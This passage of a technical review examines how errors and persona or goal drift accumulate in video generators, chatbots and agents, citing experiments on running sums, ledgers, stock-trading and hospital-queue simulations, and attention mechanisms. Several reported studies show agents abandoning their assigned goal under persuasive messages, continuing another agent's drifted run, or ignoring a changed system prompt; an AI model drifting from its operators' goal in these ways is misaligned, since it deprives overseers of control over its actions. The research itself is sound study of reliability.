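The first term, ε, is the error the model would make even with a clean history. The second depends on how much the noise in the history differs between training and use, and κ sets its weight. The last is the inherited error, which each step multiplies by L.

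One unit of error in the first chunk contributes at most 1 + L + L² + … to the total over the video. For a video of 50 chunks:

| L | Total contribution of one unit in the first chunk | Amount left in chunk 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 10 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 50 | 1 |
| 1.05 | about 209 | 10.9 |

If every chunk adds one unit of new error, the numbers in the middle column also bound the error in the fiftieth chunk. As chunks are added, this bound levels off near 10 when L = 0.9, rises in a straight line when L = 1, and accelerates when L = 1.05, so a small change in L is enough to make a stable video unstable.

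These are upper limits under an idealised model. L is a worst-case figure, so actual errors can shrink even when L is above 1. The numbers in the table illustrate the formula and were not measured on a real model. L may also differ between features of the same video. A model that copies the jacket's colour from chunk to chunk would have an L near 1 for colour, so a small shift would persist without growing. The same model could have an L above 1 for contrast and gradually oversaturate the picture. That would explain why identity can drift in a video that still looks sharp, though nobody appears to have measured the two separately.

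*Cycle-World* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar bound, in which error can grow as C^n over n steps. The method uses a second network to predict each chunk's predecessor, and the bound assumes that two chunks differ by at most C times the difference between their predicted predecessors. This is hard to accept for ordinary video. A man at a junction may turn left or right, and both continuations have the same past, so either they must be nearly identical or C must be enormous. The method may still work, but the bound is weak evidence that errors grow exponentially in practice.

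### Drift that settles

If L is below 1, drift stops growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that conversations behave like this. At each turn, they compare the probabilities that a test model gives to possible next tokens with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, given the same conversation and the user's original goal. The gap D_t is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Their model of how it changes is

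D_(t+1) = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t,

where g is a systematic push that depends on the current gap, η is bounded noise, and δ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder of the goal. If g pulls large gaps back down, D settles around a level D* at which the average change is zero.

In one test, models repeatedly rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pushed for a more casual style. The gap fluctuated over eight turns but did not grow sharply. It also stayed within a fairly narrow range in simulated retail and airline conversations, where the test models played the customers. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 of those conversations reduced the average gap by 6% to 12%, and a judge's ratings of how well the customers kept to their profiles and goals rose by 16% to 27%.

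The evidence for a restoring force is weaker than it looks. Dongre and colleagues plotted each change in the gap against its current size and took a negative slope as evidence of a pull toward D*. Without reminders, the slopes for the three models in their table were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. But the slope would be −1 if the gap varied randomly around a fixed average, independently of the previous turn. A high value would usually be followed by a lower one because most values are lower. So these slopes fit a model that never accumulates drift at least as well as one that accumulates it and then recovers.

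One fitted slope, −2.44 for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, contradicts the theory. In the linear model, this slope means that each deviation overshoots the equilibrium and ends up larger on the other side. This is more likely noise than a real instability, because an eight-turn run provides only seven changes. Reminders also raised the estimated D* for the 70-billion-parameter Llama from 14.8 to 15.7, while lowering it for the 8-billion-parameter one.

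The comparison is also limited because the reference model receives the same history. If a long conversation moved both models toward the same new character, the gap between them would stay flat. The results are decent evidence that these models did not steadily diverge from GPT-4.1 over short conversations, but they can't rule out shared drift.

### A character inferred from context

Drift in common is what one would expect if a persona is something a model infers. Training text has many authors, and predicting the next word is easier for a model that can work out what sort of person is writing. On this account, the model in effect weighs several possible characters c:

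P(next words | context) = Σ P(c | context) · P(next words | c, context).

Suppose the speaker is either a reserved assistant or a chatty friend, with initial odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the assistant, and each new line of the conversation is twice as likely if the speaker is the friend. The probability that the speaker is the assistant starts at 95% and falls to 54% after four lines, 37% after five and about 2% after ten. A single passage that was 100 times as likely if the speaker is the friend would reduce it from 95% to 16% at once. The character can change gradually or immediately, depending on how much evidence arrives at a time.

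This example contains no mistakes. The user's words count as evidence about the character as much as the model's own, so a conversation could change the character even if every answer were flawless. Even a perfect predictor would change character. The change is desirable when a user asks for a pirate. It becomes a fault when the model reads too much into the context, for example when hours of debugging make it act, unasked, like a programmer with favourite languages.

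Sinha and colleagues propose something similar for mistakes. They suggest that because models mostly learn to predict the most likely continuation, a history full of errors makes another error the likely next step.

The idea also applies to video. Recent frames with an orange jacket are evidence that the jacket is orange, even if the opening frame shows a different color. Training only on real footage never teaches a model to give the opening frame more weight than the later frames it generated. On this view, exposure bias means that the model treats its own output as a reliable record even though it may contain errors.

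### Is text sturdier than video?

In *On "Error Accumulation" in Causal AR World Models*, Cai gives two reasons why errors build up less in language models. First, a language model always picks from a fixed vocabulary. If it gives the right word a probability of 0.88 when it should be 0.90, it will usually still pick that word, and the error won't appear in its history. A video model that makes a colour 2% too warm adds that colour to its history.

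*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) compares imitating discrete choices with imitating continuous ones, such as the forces a robot applies. Errors compound at most polynomially with length for discrete choices, but they can compound exponentially for continuous actions, even in a system that damps disturbances by itself. The exponential result applies to simple imitators whose actions vary smoothly with the situation, apart from noise that is the same everywhere. Diffusion models and models that produce several actions at a time can avoid this exponential growth. In a simulation built to be difficult, a diffusion model did better than plain imitation, and producing actions in groups of four or eight helped further. Video generators are diffusion models that work in chunks, so the theorem does not show that their errors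 must grow exponentially.

Cai's reason explains why text doesn't blur, but not why a persona would stay consistent, because the vocabulary does little to protect a persona. "Certainly" and "Sure thing, buddy" both consist entirely of valid tokens, but only the first suits a reserved assistant. Picking from a list removes small errors but leaves larger ones, and an unsuitable word enters the history just as a suitable one does.

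The second reason is the breadth of the training text. Language models have seen so much bad and unusual writing that they can continue even gibberish with something vaguely coherent. A commenter on *Contra LeCun* similarly argued that grammar should stay sound at any length because the internet is full of small slips followed by correct text. The same commenter expected more trouble with scientific papers, since researchers rarely publish the mistakes they made along the way. In a parallel result, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that simple imitation avoids severe compounding of errors if the expert's examples are spread widely enough around the usual path. Cai also reports that the researchers developing FramePack, a video system, saw less accumulated error when the prompt matched something very common in the training data, such as a walk through a city.

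Broad training data probably helps a model stay coherent, but it could also make it easier for the model to lose a character. A model trained on text from every kind of speaker has more characters to slip into, and can play each of them fluently. Text in which someone falls out of character and then returns to it would help, but it is probably much rarer than text with corrected grammar. Cai's two reasons therefore explain fairly convincingly why language models stay fluent in long conversations, but give almost no reason to expect a stable persona.

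### What each theory predicts

The theories differ most clearly in when they expect drift, which way it should go, and what would undo it.

| Theory | Timing | Direction | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, permanent errors (LeCun) | The chance of a flawless run falls from the first step | None predicted | None, by assumption |
| Unfamiliar states (Ross and colleagues) | Cost can grow with the square of the length, or linearly after training on the model's own states | Away from the training examples | Depends on whether an expert could recover from the same position |
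| History forgetting (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) | Sudden, when the model needs something no longer in its input | Toward any plausible substitute | Returns if the missing material does |
| Multiplied error (Li and colleagues) | Levels off if L is below 1, accelerates if L is above 1 | None predicted | Old errors fade only if L is below 1, so early repair matters most when L is above 1 |
| Bounded drift (Dongre and colleagues) | Settles, then fluctuates | Toward a typical gap from the reference model | Reminders lower the level |
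| Inferred character | As soon as the evidence arrives | Toward the character the context suggests | Contrary evidence, or removing the context, brings the old character back |

The timing of drift seen so far points to different theories for video and language models. The steady loss of likeness in *Custom Forcing* is what small accumulating errors would produce, while the early, full shift in persona that Ding and colleagues often found better fits the theory that the model infers its character from the history. But a persona that changes early and then stays put also fits bounded drift with a low L, so timing can't distinguish inference from bounded drift. Editing the history is a better test. If errors cause the drift, correcting them should restore the model even when the topic and length stay the same. If the model infers its character, even a history without errors can change it.

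## Experiments that change the history and hold the model fixed

A long run that goes wrong usually contains many mistakes. The early ones may have caused the later ones, or the task may have been hard from start to finish. According to *The Cost of Failure* (2026), we can't tell which from ordinary records of agents at work, because harder tasks both produce more errors and succeed less often.

An experiment can separate the two by keeping the model and the next step the same and swapping a clean history for a flawed one:

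effect = f(x, h_flawed) − f(x, h_clean),

where x is the next step, h is the history, and f is a score for the output, averaged over many runs. Suppose a model adds the next number correctly 90% of the time after a correct history, and 60% of the time after an equally long history in which half the answers are wrong. The addition is no harder and the context no longer, so the wrong answers must account for the 30 points.

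*The Cost of Failure* applies this design to agents in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household chores. Inserting two failed actions into an agent's history lowered its success rate by about 6 percentage points. A failed command can leave the simulated house unchanged, so the agent faces the same rooms and objects with a different history.

### Wrong answers in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues give a model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the user sends a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with only the new total. If the total is 57 and the word "doubt" stands for −64, the right reply is −7. Models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers. But when they had to do both, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison,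 made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, which a constant error rate can't explain. The cause was either the longer context or the errors in it. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of wrong totals. They counted a new reply as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. Without this rule, a single wrong total would have made every later reply count as an error.

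They then compared accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier reply was correct, any decline since the first turn had to come from length. Larger models declined less, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still almost perfect. But when the researchers raised the share of wrong replies in the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily, even in those largest models. Scale had largely solved the problem with long contexts, at least up to 100 turns, but not self-conditioning. This may be because larger models are better at picking up patterns from examples, even when the examples are their own mistakes.

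Thinking models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer, did not show the effect. Qwen3 models in thinking mode kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier reply was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier replies, so they may have avoided the effect by ignoring those replies rather than by detecting the errors in them. Ignoring them works here because the user's words are all still in the context. It would help less in a task where the model's own earlier output is the only record of something it needs.

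Other remedies were less effective. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. When told to recheck the previous total on every turn, Gemma3 models improved at first but ran out of context sooner, and Qwen3 thinking models made new arithmetic mistakes during the check. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped considerably, but only because the latest total is all the model needs.

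A side finding is closer to persona than the wrong sums are. When earlier replies in the history contained no written reasoning, Gemma3 models stopped writing out their reasoning, even if the instructions explicitly asked for it. The models copied the form of their earlier answers instead of following the instruction, and this did not require any of those answers to be wrong.

The errors probably don't have to be the model's own to do harm. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers into the context as either the assistant's earlier mistakes or the user's. Reinforcement learning with synthetic errors raised accuracy over ordinary reinforcement learning by 43% when the mistakes were the assistant's and by 60% when they were the user's, so both kinds had lowered accuracy substantially.

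The effect of the history also depends on the prompt. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) ran the same 36-turn dialogues with either the model's own replies or the real controller's in the history. Under light prompts, the model did equally well with either history. Under one overloaded prompt, the model with its own replies in the history got worse within ten turns and never recovered. At one point it answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handoff, which it made correctly once the researchers restored the real controller's replies.

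Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20% to 48% resembled it, depending on the benchmark. These estimates come from reading transcripts without changing the history, so they are much weaker evidence than the running-sum experiment.

### Which part of the task fails

A wrong total does not show whether the model misread the dictionary, added badly or lost its place. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored steps like these separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, processed a ledger of 400 records, each with a code, two numbers and a random token. For each record it had to write how many records it had seen so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and the token. If the code had appeared before, it had to report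 a duplicate instead. The model's own answers stayed in its history. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines.

The counter never failed in 8,000 steps on each machine. Copying and adding stayed roughly as reliable as at the start, though they may have declined modestly. Duplicate recognition got clearly worse. On the first machine, its error rate rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 afterwards. Some of the late errors were missed duplicates of codes last seen 150 or 300 records earlier, a distance that can't occur near the start. Others were false alarms, which rose from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740.

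Self-conditioning doesn't seem necessary for this decline. When Serval counted only steps with no errors of any kind in the history, the rate of duplicate errors still rose on that machine, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Five errors is a small number, but the second machine gave almost the same result.

Serval then edited the history. Shortly after step 100, the software changed the counter in the model's latest answer to ten more than the correct value. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still off by exactly ten when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. This differs from self-conditioning because each new answer correctly added one to the last, so it would have counted as right under the scoring rule of Sinha and colleagues. The old error neither grew nor shrank, which corresponds to L = 1 in the bound by Li and colleagues.

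Reminding the model of the true count before each new record corrected the counter within two steps in all 20 runs. In a harder test, Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record and followed each run for 200 steps. The counter then failed in 15 of 20 runs. It failed in none when the reminder followed the irrelevant text, and in 19 when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder. A single reminder was less reliable. Of the 15 runs in which the counter failed and the model got a single reminder, eight recovered for at least five steps, but four of those later failed again.

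The reminders came from software that had the right answer, and an agent at work often doesn't have such software. Sink frames in video are a closer match because they are present for every new chunk, but LongLive still drifts with them. Serval's counter is also a very simple fact to remember, and the instructions told the model to continue the count, so a model that followed them literally would carry the wrong value forward.

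### A goal under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built the stock-trading simulation that Menon and colleagues later adapted, in which every stock suits either the profit goal or the emissions goal. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds per condition.

Their two drift scores differ from the later portfolio score of Menon and colleagues. Drift through action is the drop in the share of available money that the agent put into the right stocks, measured against an undisturbed baseline run. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction is the extra share of the final portfolio that remains in the wrong stocks because the agent failed to sell them. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

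In the first test, the agents received news reports and emails that favoured the opposite goal, though none directly told them to switch goals. With a plain system prompt, scores after 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted most from the profit goal. Adding an instruction to pursue "your one and only goal" and ignore the other nearly eliminated drift. Messages caused the most drift when they appealed to helpfulness or to avoiding harm, for example by explaining how a change of strategy would help pension funds. So part of this drift was probably a response to new arguments and had little to do with a long history.

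In the second test, the pressure came from the history itself. The system prompt made low emissions the final goal but told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a set size. The agent had to check the fund's size itself and sell its high-emission stocks once the fund reached the target. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. The researchers resampled runs where necessary so that every agent finished this phase with more than 95% of its portfolio in profit stocks.

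All the models drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift through action in 240 runs, and in the hardest condition, with contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, it drifted only slightly through inaction, by failing to sell some investments. Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action, meaning the models were worse at undoing old investments than at making the right new ones.

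Arike and colleagues changed the history in three ways to find out what caused the drift. First, they replaced the whole profit phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower than in the original runs, apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell, so distance from the system prompt explains little of the drift.

Next, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern in their history. This is weaker support than it appears, because an agent that copies nonsense cannot trade, and the score counts not trading as drift from the goal. Most of the correlations between the models' drift in this experiment and their drift in the original runs were also not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues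 call the evidence only suggestive.

Finally, they swapped histories between the best and worst models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a profit phase written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made some wrong investments when it continued one written by GPT-4o mini, which it had never done after its own. Most of the differences were not significant, and a large gap between the models remained whichever history they received. Both the history and the model therefore seem to matter, but we can't tell from this test how much each contributes.

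### Taking over a weaker agent's run

Menon and colleagues made the swap their main experiment. They tested models from 2025 (GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and the standard and thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and included GPT-4o mini as a link to the earlier work. They ran each condition in the trading simulation with ten seeds.

Under direct pressure, the newer models all stayed at or near a drift score of zero for 30 steps, and only GPT-4o mini drifted. The researchers then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had already abandoned the profit goal and had each newer model continue it for ten more steps. The system prompt still set profit as the goal.

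Many of the models that had resisted the pressure now continued the drift. The table combines this result with those of two other tests, one where the system prompt reverses the goal midway and one where a user's message contradicts it.

| Model | Continuing the drifted run | Adopts a reversed goal | Obeys the system prompt over the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returns to the assigned goal | Yes | Always |
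| GPT-5-mini | Returns to the assigned goal | Yes | Always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Usually identifies the goal but pursues it poorly | Yes | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Takes up the drift | Yes | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Usually identifies the goal but pursues it poorly | Usually | More often than without thinking |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some drift | No | Rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | Takes up the drift | No | More often than all but the GPT-5 models |

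Thinking helped, but it did not fully solve the problem as it had for the running sum. Obedience to the system prompt did not predict which models would resist. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt over the user more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but it failed to adopt a reversed goal that Gemini adopted every time. GPT-5-mini returned fully to the profit goal only when the prompt explicitly said that money already invested had to serve that goal too.

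The takeover was harder when GPT-4o mini's run included a planned change of goal. After a 32-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a score of zero within ten steps. After a 16-step first phase, the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash did too.

The reversal test is especially useful for choosing between theories of drift because the history contained no mistakes. An agent correctly pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then edited the original system prompt to demand low emissions, without announcing the change, and observed the same agent for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually noticed the change, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate". For the first two models, a history of correctly pursuing one goal outweighed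 an explicit instruction to pursue another. The theory that a model infers its role from context predicts this result, whereas the theory that errors cause further errors does not. The test was unusual, though, because the transcript gave the agent good reason to think that its goal was still profit.

The hospital-queue simulation, which Menon and colleagues ran with five seeds, gives some reason not to generalise from stock trading. Messages about deaths and bad publicity pressured the agents to put the sickest patients first instead of the insured ones. Nearly all the newer models recovered when they took over from GPT-4o mini here. Only Qwen3-235B kept drifting noticeably after the run under pressure, and only it and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash did so after the run with a change of goal. Direct pressure was slightly more effective than in trading, and caused both the standard Gemini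 2.5 Flash and the thinking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to drift.

Menon and colleagues suggest that recovery was easier because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Another likely reason is that mistakes in the queue disappeared without the agent correcting them, since patients leave when doctors see them. A bad stock stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it.

That difference points to a gap in the takeover experiments. The new agent inherited both a transcript that showed the wrong goal and a portfolio full of the wrong stocks from GPT-4o mini. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that the work on self-conditioning used injected histories with no environment, so it could not separate the effect of a bad record from that of a bad situation. As its title indicates, deleting the record of an error can make things worse if the error's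 consequences remain. An agent with a clean transcript and an unexplained portfolio of wind-farm shares might not realise that anything needed fixing. To separate the two causes in trading, researchers would have to test all four combinations of clean and drifted transcripts with clean and drifted portfolios.

### One noisy chunk, two histories

Video allows an even closer comparison, because the researcher can hold the half-finished output fixed as well as the model. Wang and colleagues used this to study the causes of quality loss in their work on Clean Forcing. The models they tested remove noise by predicting a velocity, which is the direction and rate at which the noisy picture should change at each step. The researchers took a chunk from a video that had started to drift, added a known amount of noise to get a noisy state z, and ran the same network on it twice. The only difference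 was the history in its context:

Δ = v(z, h_clean) − v(z, h_drifted).

If the history had no effect, Δ would be zero. The network's estimate of the finished picture shifts by Δ multiplied by the noise level, so the same Δ produces a shift nine times as large at a noise level of 0.9 as at 0.1.

They repeated the comparison with different random noise and asked how much of the gap stayed the same:

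systematic share = |mean Δ|² / (|mean Δ|² + variance of Δ).

If the mean gap has length 1 and the variance is 0.05, the share is 1/1.05, or about 95%. The measured share was close to this, ranging from 89% to 99% across noise levels on three base models. A given drifted history therefore pushes the next chunk in nearly the same direction whatever noise the chunk starts from. So drift is not just random jitter, and a second network could learn to predict the push and cancel it.

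The figure describes repeated draws of noise with one pair of histories. Another pair could have a quite different gap, so the figure does not show that all videos drift in the same direction. The gap may also include differences other than damage. The drifted video began with the first frames of the clean clip and had the same caption, but the two then diverged. If a woman turned her head in only one of them, that difference would also be part of Δ.

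### Training a corrector

The second half of the study does change the model slightly. Wang and colleagues left the original weights unchanged and trained an add-on of 5.9 million parameters, 0.4% of the size of the base model. It was trained to predict, from the drifted history, the velocity that the original network would have predicted from the clean history.

The researchers trained the corrector in two stages. It first learned from videos generated by the uncorrected model. The researchers then followed DAgger, the method of Ross and colleagues, by generating new videos with the corrector running and adding them to the training set. They also penalised each prediction for the error it caused in the following chunk.

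The same network can produce clean histories without real footage by making a five-second clip all at once instead of chunk by chunk, which avoids the drift that builds up between chunks. Wang and colleagues trained one version of the corrector on 300 such clips and another on those clips plus 40 real ones. Training took about a day on a single graphics processor, and the corrector can be merged into the model without adding computation when the model is used.

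On 128 prompts, each producing a 50-second video, drift in picture quality fell from +11.27 to +1.65 without real video and to −0.16 with the 40 real clips. The last figure is indistinguishable from no loss of quality. Every training-free method tested on this base model made drift worse, including adding noise to the history, which raised it to +12.05.

The second stage of training reduced drift further. On extensions of about 12 seconds, the first stage alone removed 66% of the drift and the full method removed 73%, while picture quality near the end rose from 36.9 to 60.5. At 50 seconds, with the same training clips, the second stage reduced drift from +4.77 to +1.65.

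The method also worked on other models, with one revealing exception:

| Base model | Systematic share of the gap | Drift before | Drift with the corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1, 1.3 billion parameters | about 0.95 | +11.27 | +1.65 |
| Wan2.1, 14 billion parameters | 0.93 | +15.65 | +0.97 |
| Causal Forcing | 0.93–0.99 | +11.99 | +2.80 |
| Self Forcing | 0.65–0.80 | +1.08 | +8.3 |

Each row has its own corrector, and the 14-billion-parameter model made videos for only 32 prompts. The Self Forcing model had already trained on its own rollouts. It drifted little even without correction, its velocity gap was about ten times smaller, and less of that gap was systematic, so the corrector's own small mistakes outweighed its benefit. This result would be expected if training on self-made histories makes a model less sensitive to their flaws. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the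 models also differ in other ways, including the number of denoising steps.

Good scores on single steps also predicted performance on long videos poorly. When the researchers retrained 283 million parameters in place of the small add-on, the retrained model closed about 76% of the velocity gap in validation but removed only 23% of the drift when it generated video. Swapping the history at one step shows how that step responds, but the outcome over a hundred steps depends on how each response affects the steps after it.

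The evidence on identity drift is weaker than that on picture quality. Subject consistency on VBench rose from 65.7 to about 81, and similarity between the opening and closing fifths of the video rose from 0.336 to 0.679 without real clips and 0.795 with them. But similarity between frames two seconds apart rose only slightly without real clips, from 0.812 to 0.830, and fell to 0.746 with them. Some of the gain in similarity across the whole video came from scenes that stayed close to their opening. None of these scores tracks a particular face or object, so the corrector may have preserved the scene and its colours better than the person.

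### Three kinds of flawed history

All these experiments show that a model's next output can depend heavily on flaws or habits in its history. But they do not all change the history in the same way, which limits how far their results can be combined.

Sinha and colleagues inserted errors of their own choosing, as did Serval. This let them control exactly how many errors there were and when they occurred, but a random wrong total is not necessarily the mistake the model would have made. Injecting errors into written reasoning is harder, because if researchers change only the final answer, it contradicts the reasoning above it, and the model's next step may be a reaction to that contradiction.

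Menon and colleagues used another agent's whole trajectory, which contains realistic mistakes along with that agent's style, arguments and investments. In the main test, all the newer models continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so the results could reflect peculiarities of that run. The newer models had not drifted on their own under the same pressure, so their weakness is most relevant when one agent hands work to another, and much less relevant for a strong agent working alone.

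Wang and colleagues used the model's own rollout, the kind of history that matters in ordinary use. The drawback is that the clean and drifted versions differ in everything after the opening frames.

In the air-traffic study, a correct history improved some of the models' answers but introduced a new kind of error into others. The real controller's messages contained wind speeds and pressure settings, and models that had these messages in their history began to add such data to their own answers, with made-up values.

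None of these experiments measures a persona, and the closest result concerns style. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* examined real conversations and found that when models build on their own past responses, quirks of style can spread from turn to turn, along with reasoning errors and made-up facts. But a quirk of style is only a small part of a character. Ding and colleagues measured the manner of a model's answers with the model held fixed, but they replaced filler with an entire coding session, so the shift could have come from the user's messages, the tool output or the assistant's replies.

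A direct test would keep every user message in a long conversation, rewrite only the assistant lines that had strayed from the assigned character, and check whether the next answer returned to it. Developers have trained dialogue models on cleaned histories, but training changes the model as well as the history, so we can't tell from that work whether changing the history alone would be enough.

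## Evidence from inside the networks: attention and activations

Swapping one history for another shows that the history changes the output, but not how the network produces that change. Researchers have looked for the mechanism in attention, which sets how much each part of the history contributes to the next piece of output, and in activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes for every token at each layer.

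An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head gives every item in the history a weight α and outputs the weighted sum

o = Σ α_j v_j,

where v_j is the cached value for item j. A function called the softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so a head can give one item more weight only by giving others less. A large weight also matters little if the value it multiplies is close to zero.

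### A system prompt that loses its share

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation that later studies of persona drift still cite. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each under its own system prompt. For example, one copy might have to reply in French and the other to sound joyful. To test the French speaker at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a neutral question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and a program estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

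In 200 conversations between copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, the copy acting as the chatbot gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow its partner's. The 100 system prompts fell into five categories, only one of which assigned a character. The others set things like the answer format, the language or facts to remember, so the result is more about instructions in general than about personas.

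One possible cause of the drift is a loss of attention to the system prompt, measured as π, the sum of the attention weights on the prompt's tokens. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 100-token prompt would get 10% of it after 1,000 tokens and 5% after 2,000, whoever wrote the text. In the experiments, π stayed almost level while the chatbot wrote an answer, then dropped sharply between turns. Text from the other speaker seemed to lower π more than length alone did.

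They explain this geometrically. In a simplified transformer, the model's own words stay within the narrow cone of directions that the prompt's tokens occupy, while another speaker's words can widen the cone. One of their proofs shows that enough random user tokens fill the whole space, but for the 70-billion-parameter model the proof requires more than 32,000 tokens, about eight times LLaMA2's context length. A second result covers partial widening, but real messages aren't random, so the theory illustrates the effect more than it explains it.

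The measurements are also limited. The published attention curves come from one head of the 7-billion-parameter model in 12 conversations, but the drift was in the 70-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues say they observed only that falling attention and drift occur together. Their account does fit the repeated-token test by Arike and colleagues. The filler in that test added length but hardly any new directions, and it caused much less goal drift than a real history did.

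The proposed remedy, split-softmax, raises the prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, where k lies between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest so that the total stays at 100%. With k = 0.5, a prompt share of 4% becomes 20%, and the rest of the conversation falls from 96% to 80%. The researchers compared split-softmax with repeating the system prompt before user messages and with classifier-free guidance, which ran the model with and without the prompt and amplified the difference.

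Increasing the strength of any of the three methods lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For the same loss on MMLU, the chatbot followed its instructions at least as well with split-softmax as with the alternatives. Split-softmax did best early in a conversation, while repeating the prompt did better later. Guidance helped greatly in the first round but much less afterwards.

This doesn't confirm that falling attention to the prompt caused the drift, because increasing attention to an instruction should make a model follow it more closely whatever the cause. A stronger test would hold the prompt's share of attention at its first-round level and check whether the drift disappears.

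More recent work has mostly refined the terminology. In September 2026, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* still described attention decay as a hypothesis. It cites 2026 findings by Robinette and colleagues that obedience falls as conversations get longer, across several architectures. It also cites an argument by Patel and colleagues that transformers lack "executive control", meaning they can't boost the relevant instruction as competing text accumulates.

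*Rhea* (2025) attributes failures such as forgetting to begin every reply with the letter "o" to three processes. In attention pollution, early errors spread to later turns. In attention dilution, the model's own redundant output crowds out the user's instructions. In attention drift, attention shifts from standing instructions to nearby text. The distinction is useful because the processes need different fixes. Repeating the instruction should help against dilution, but it leaves the early errors in the history.

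Li and colleagues end with a broader diagnosis, that developers trained these chatbots to continue text or answer single questions but deployed them in open-ended conversations. This mismatch sounds much like exposure bias, but some of the unfamiliar text comes from the user, so training a chatbot on its own output would address only part of the problem.

### From sink tokens to sink frames

Most attention heads in language models also put a surprising amount of weight on the first few tokens of the context, whatever those tokens mean. The weights must add up to 1, so when no token is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere, and the first tokens are the only ones that every later token can attend to. Researchers call these first tokens attention sinks, an idea that video researchers have borrowed. StreamingLLM, a 2023 method, kept them permanently in an otherwise rolling cache, which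 let language models generate text well beyond their training length.

*LONGLIVE* (2025), which introduced the video model of that name, did the same with the first chunk of a video. Huang and colleagues had reported that sinks alone did not stop long videos from collapsing, but the LongLive researchers found that sinks worked once the model was also trained on its own rollouts of up to a minute. In ten-second tests, nine recent frames plus three sink frames (all in compressed form) kept the subject and background nearly as consistent as a window of 21 recent frames. The shorter window with sinks also cut computing time by 28%.

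However, long rollouts in training may not be necessary. Yi and colleagues added sinks to the original Self Forcing model without further training. They agree that simply copying StreamingLLM produces stagnant, degraded video. Their version devotes about half of the cache to opening frames and renumbers them so that they appear recent. On 50-second videos for 21 prompts, larger sinks helped the videos lose less aesthetic quality and match their prompts better.

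Neither of those scores compares a subject with its earlier appearance. At 30 seconds, the larger sink alone improved motion from 36.6 to 48.6 but hardly changed picture quality or the match with the prompt. The full method, which adds a second component that discards less useful parts of the cache, beat LongLive in 72% of human judgments of subject consistency, even though LongLive scored higher on VBench's measure of it.

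*Disen-Forcing* (Yu, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2026) reports another exception. Training Self Forcing with a three-frame sink, on rollouts of only five seconds, reduced the loss of picture quality on one-minute videos from 12.73 to 3.10. Training with the sink in place may therefore be enough. The cache held only nine compressed frames and a training clip had 21, so the model already had to work with a rolling cache during training.

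### A few heads hold on to the opening

Yu and colleagues then asked whether opening frames work like the attention sinks in language models. They measured how much attention each head paid to the first frames and to the current ones, averaged over 50 prompts. Most heads attended mainly to the current frames, but a small group, which they call anchor heads, kept attending to the opening frames throughout the video. These heads were concentrated in layer 18 and layers 22 to 24 of the network's 30 layers.

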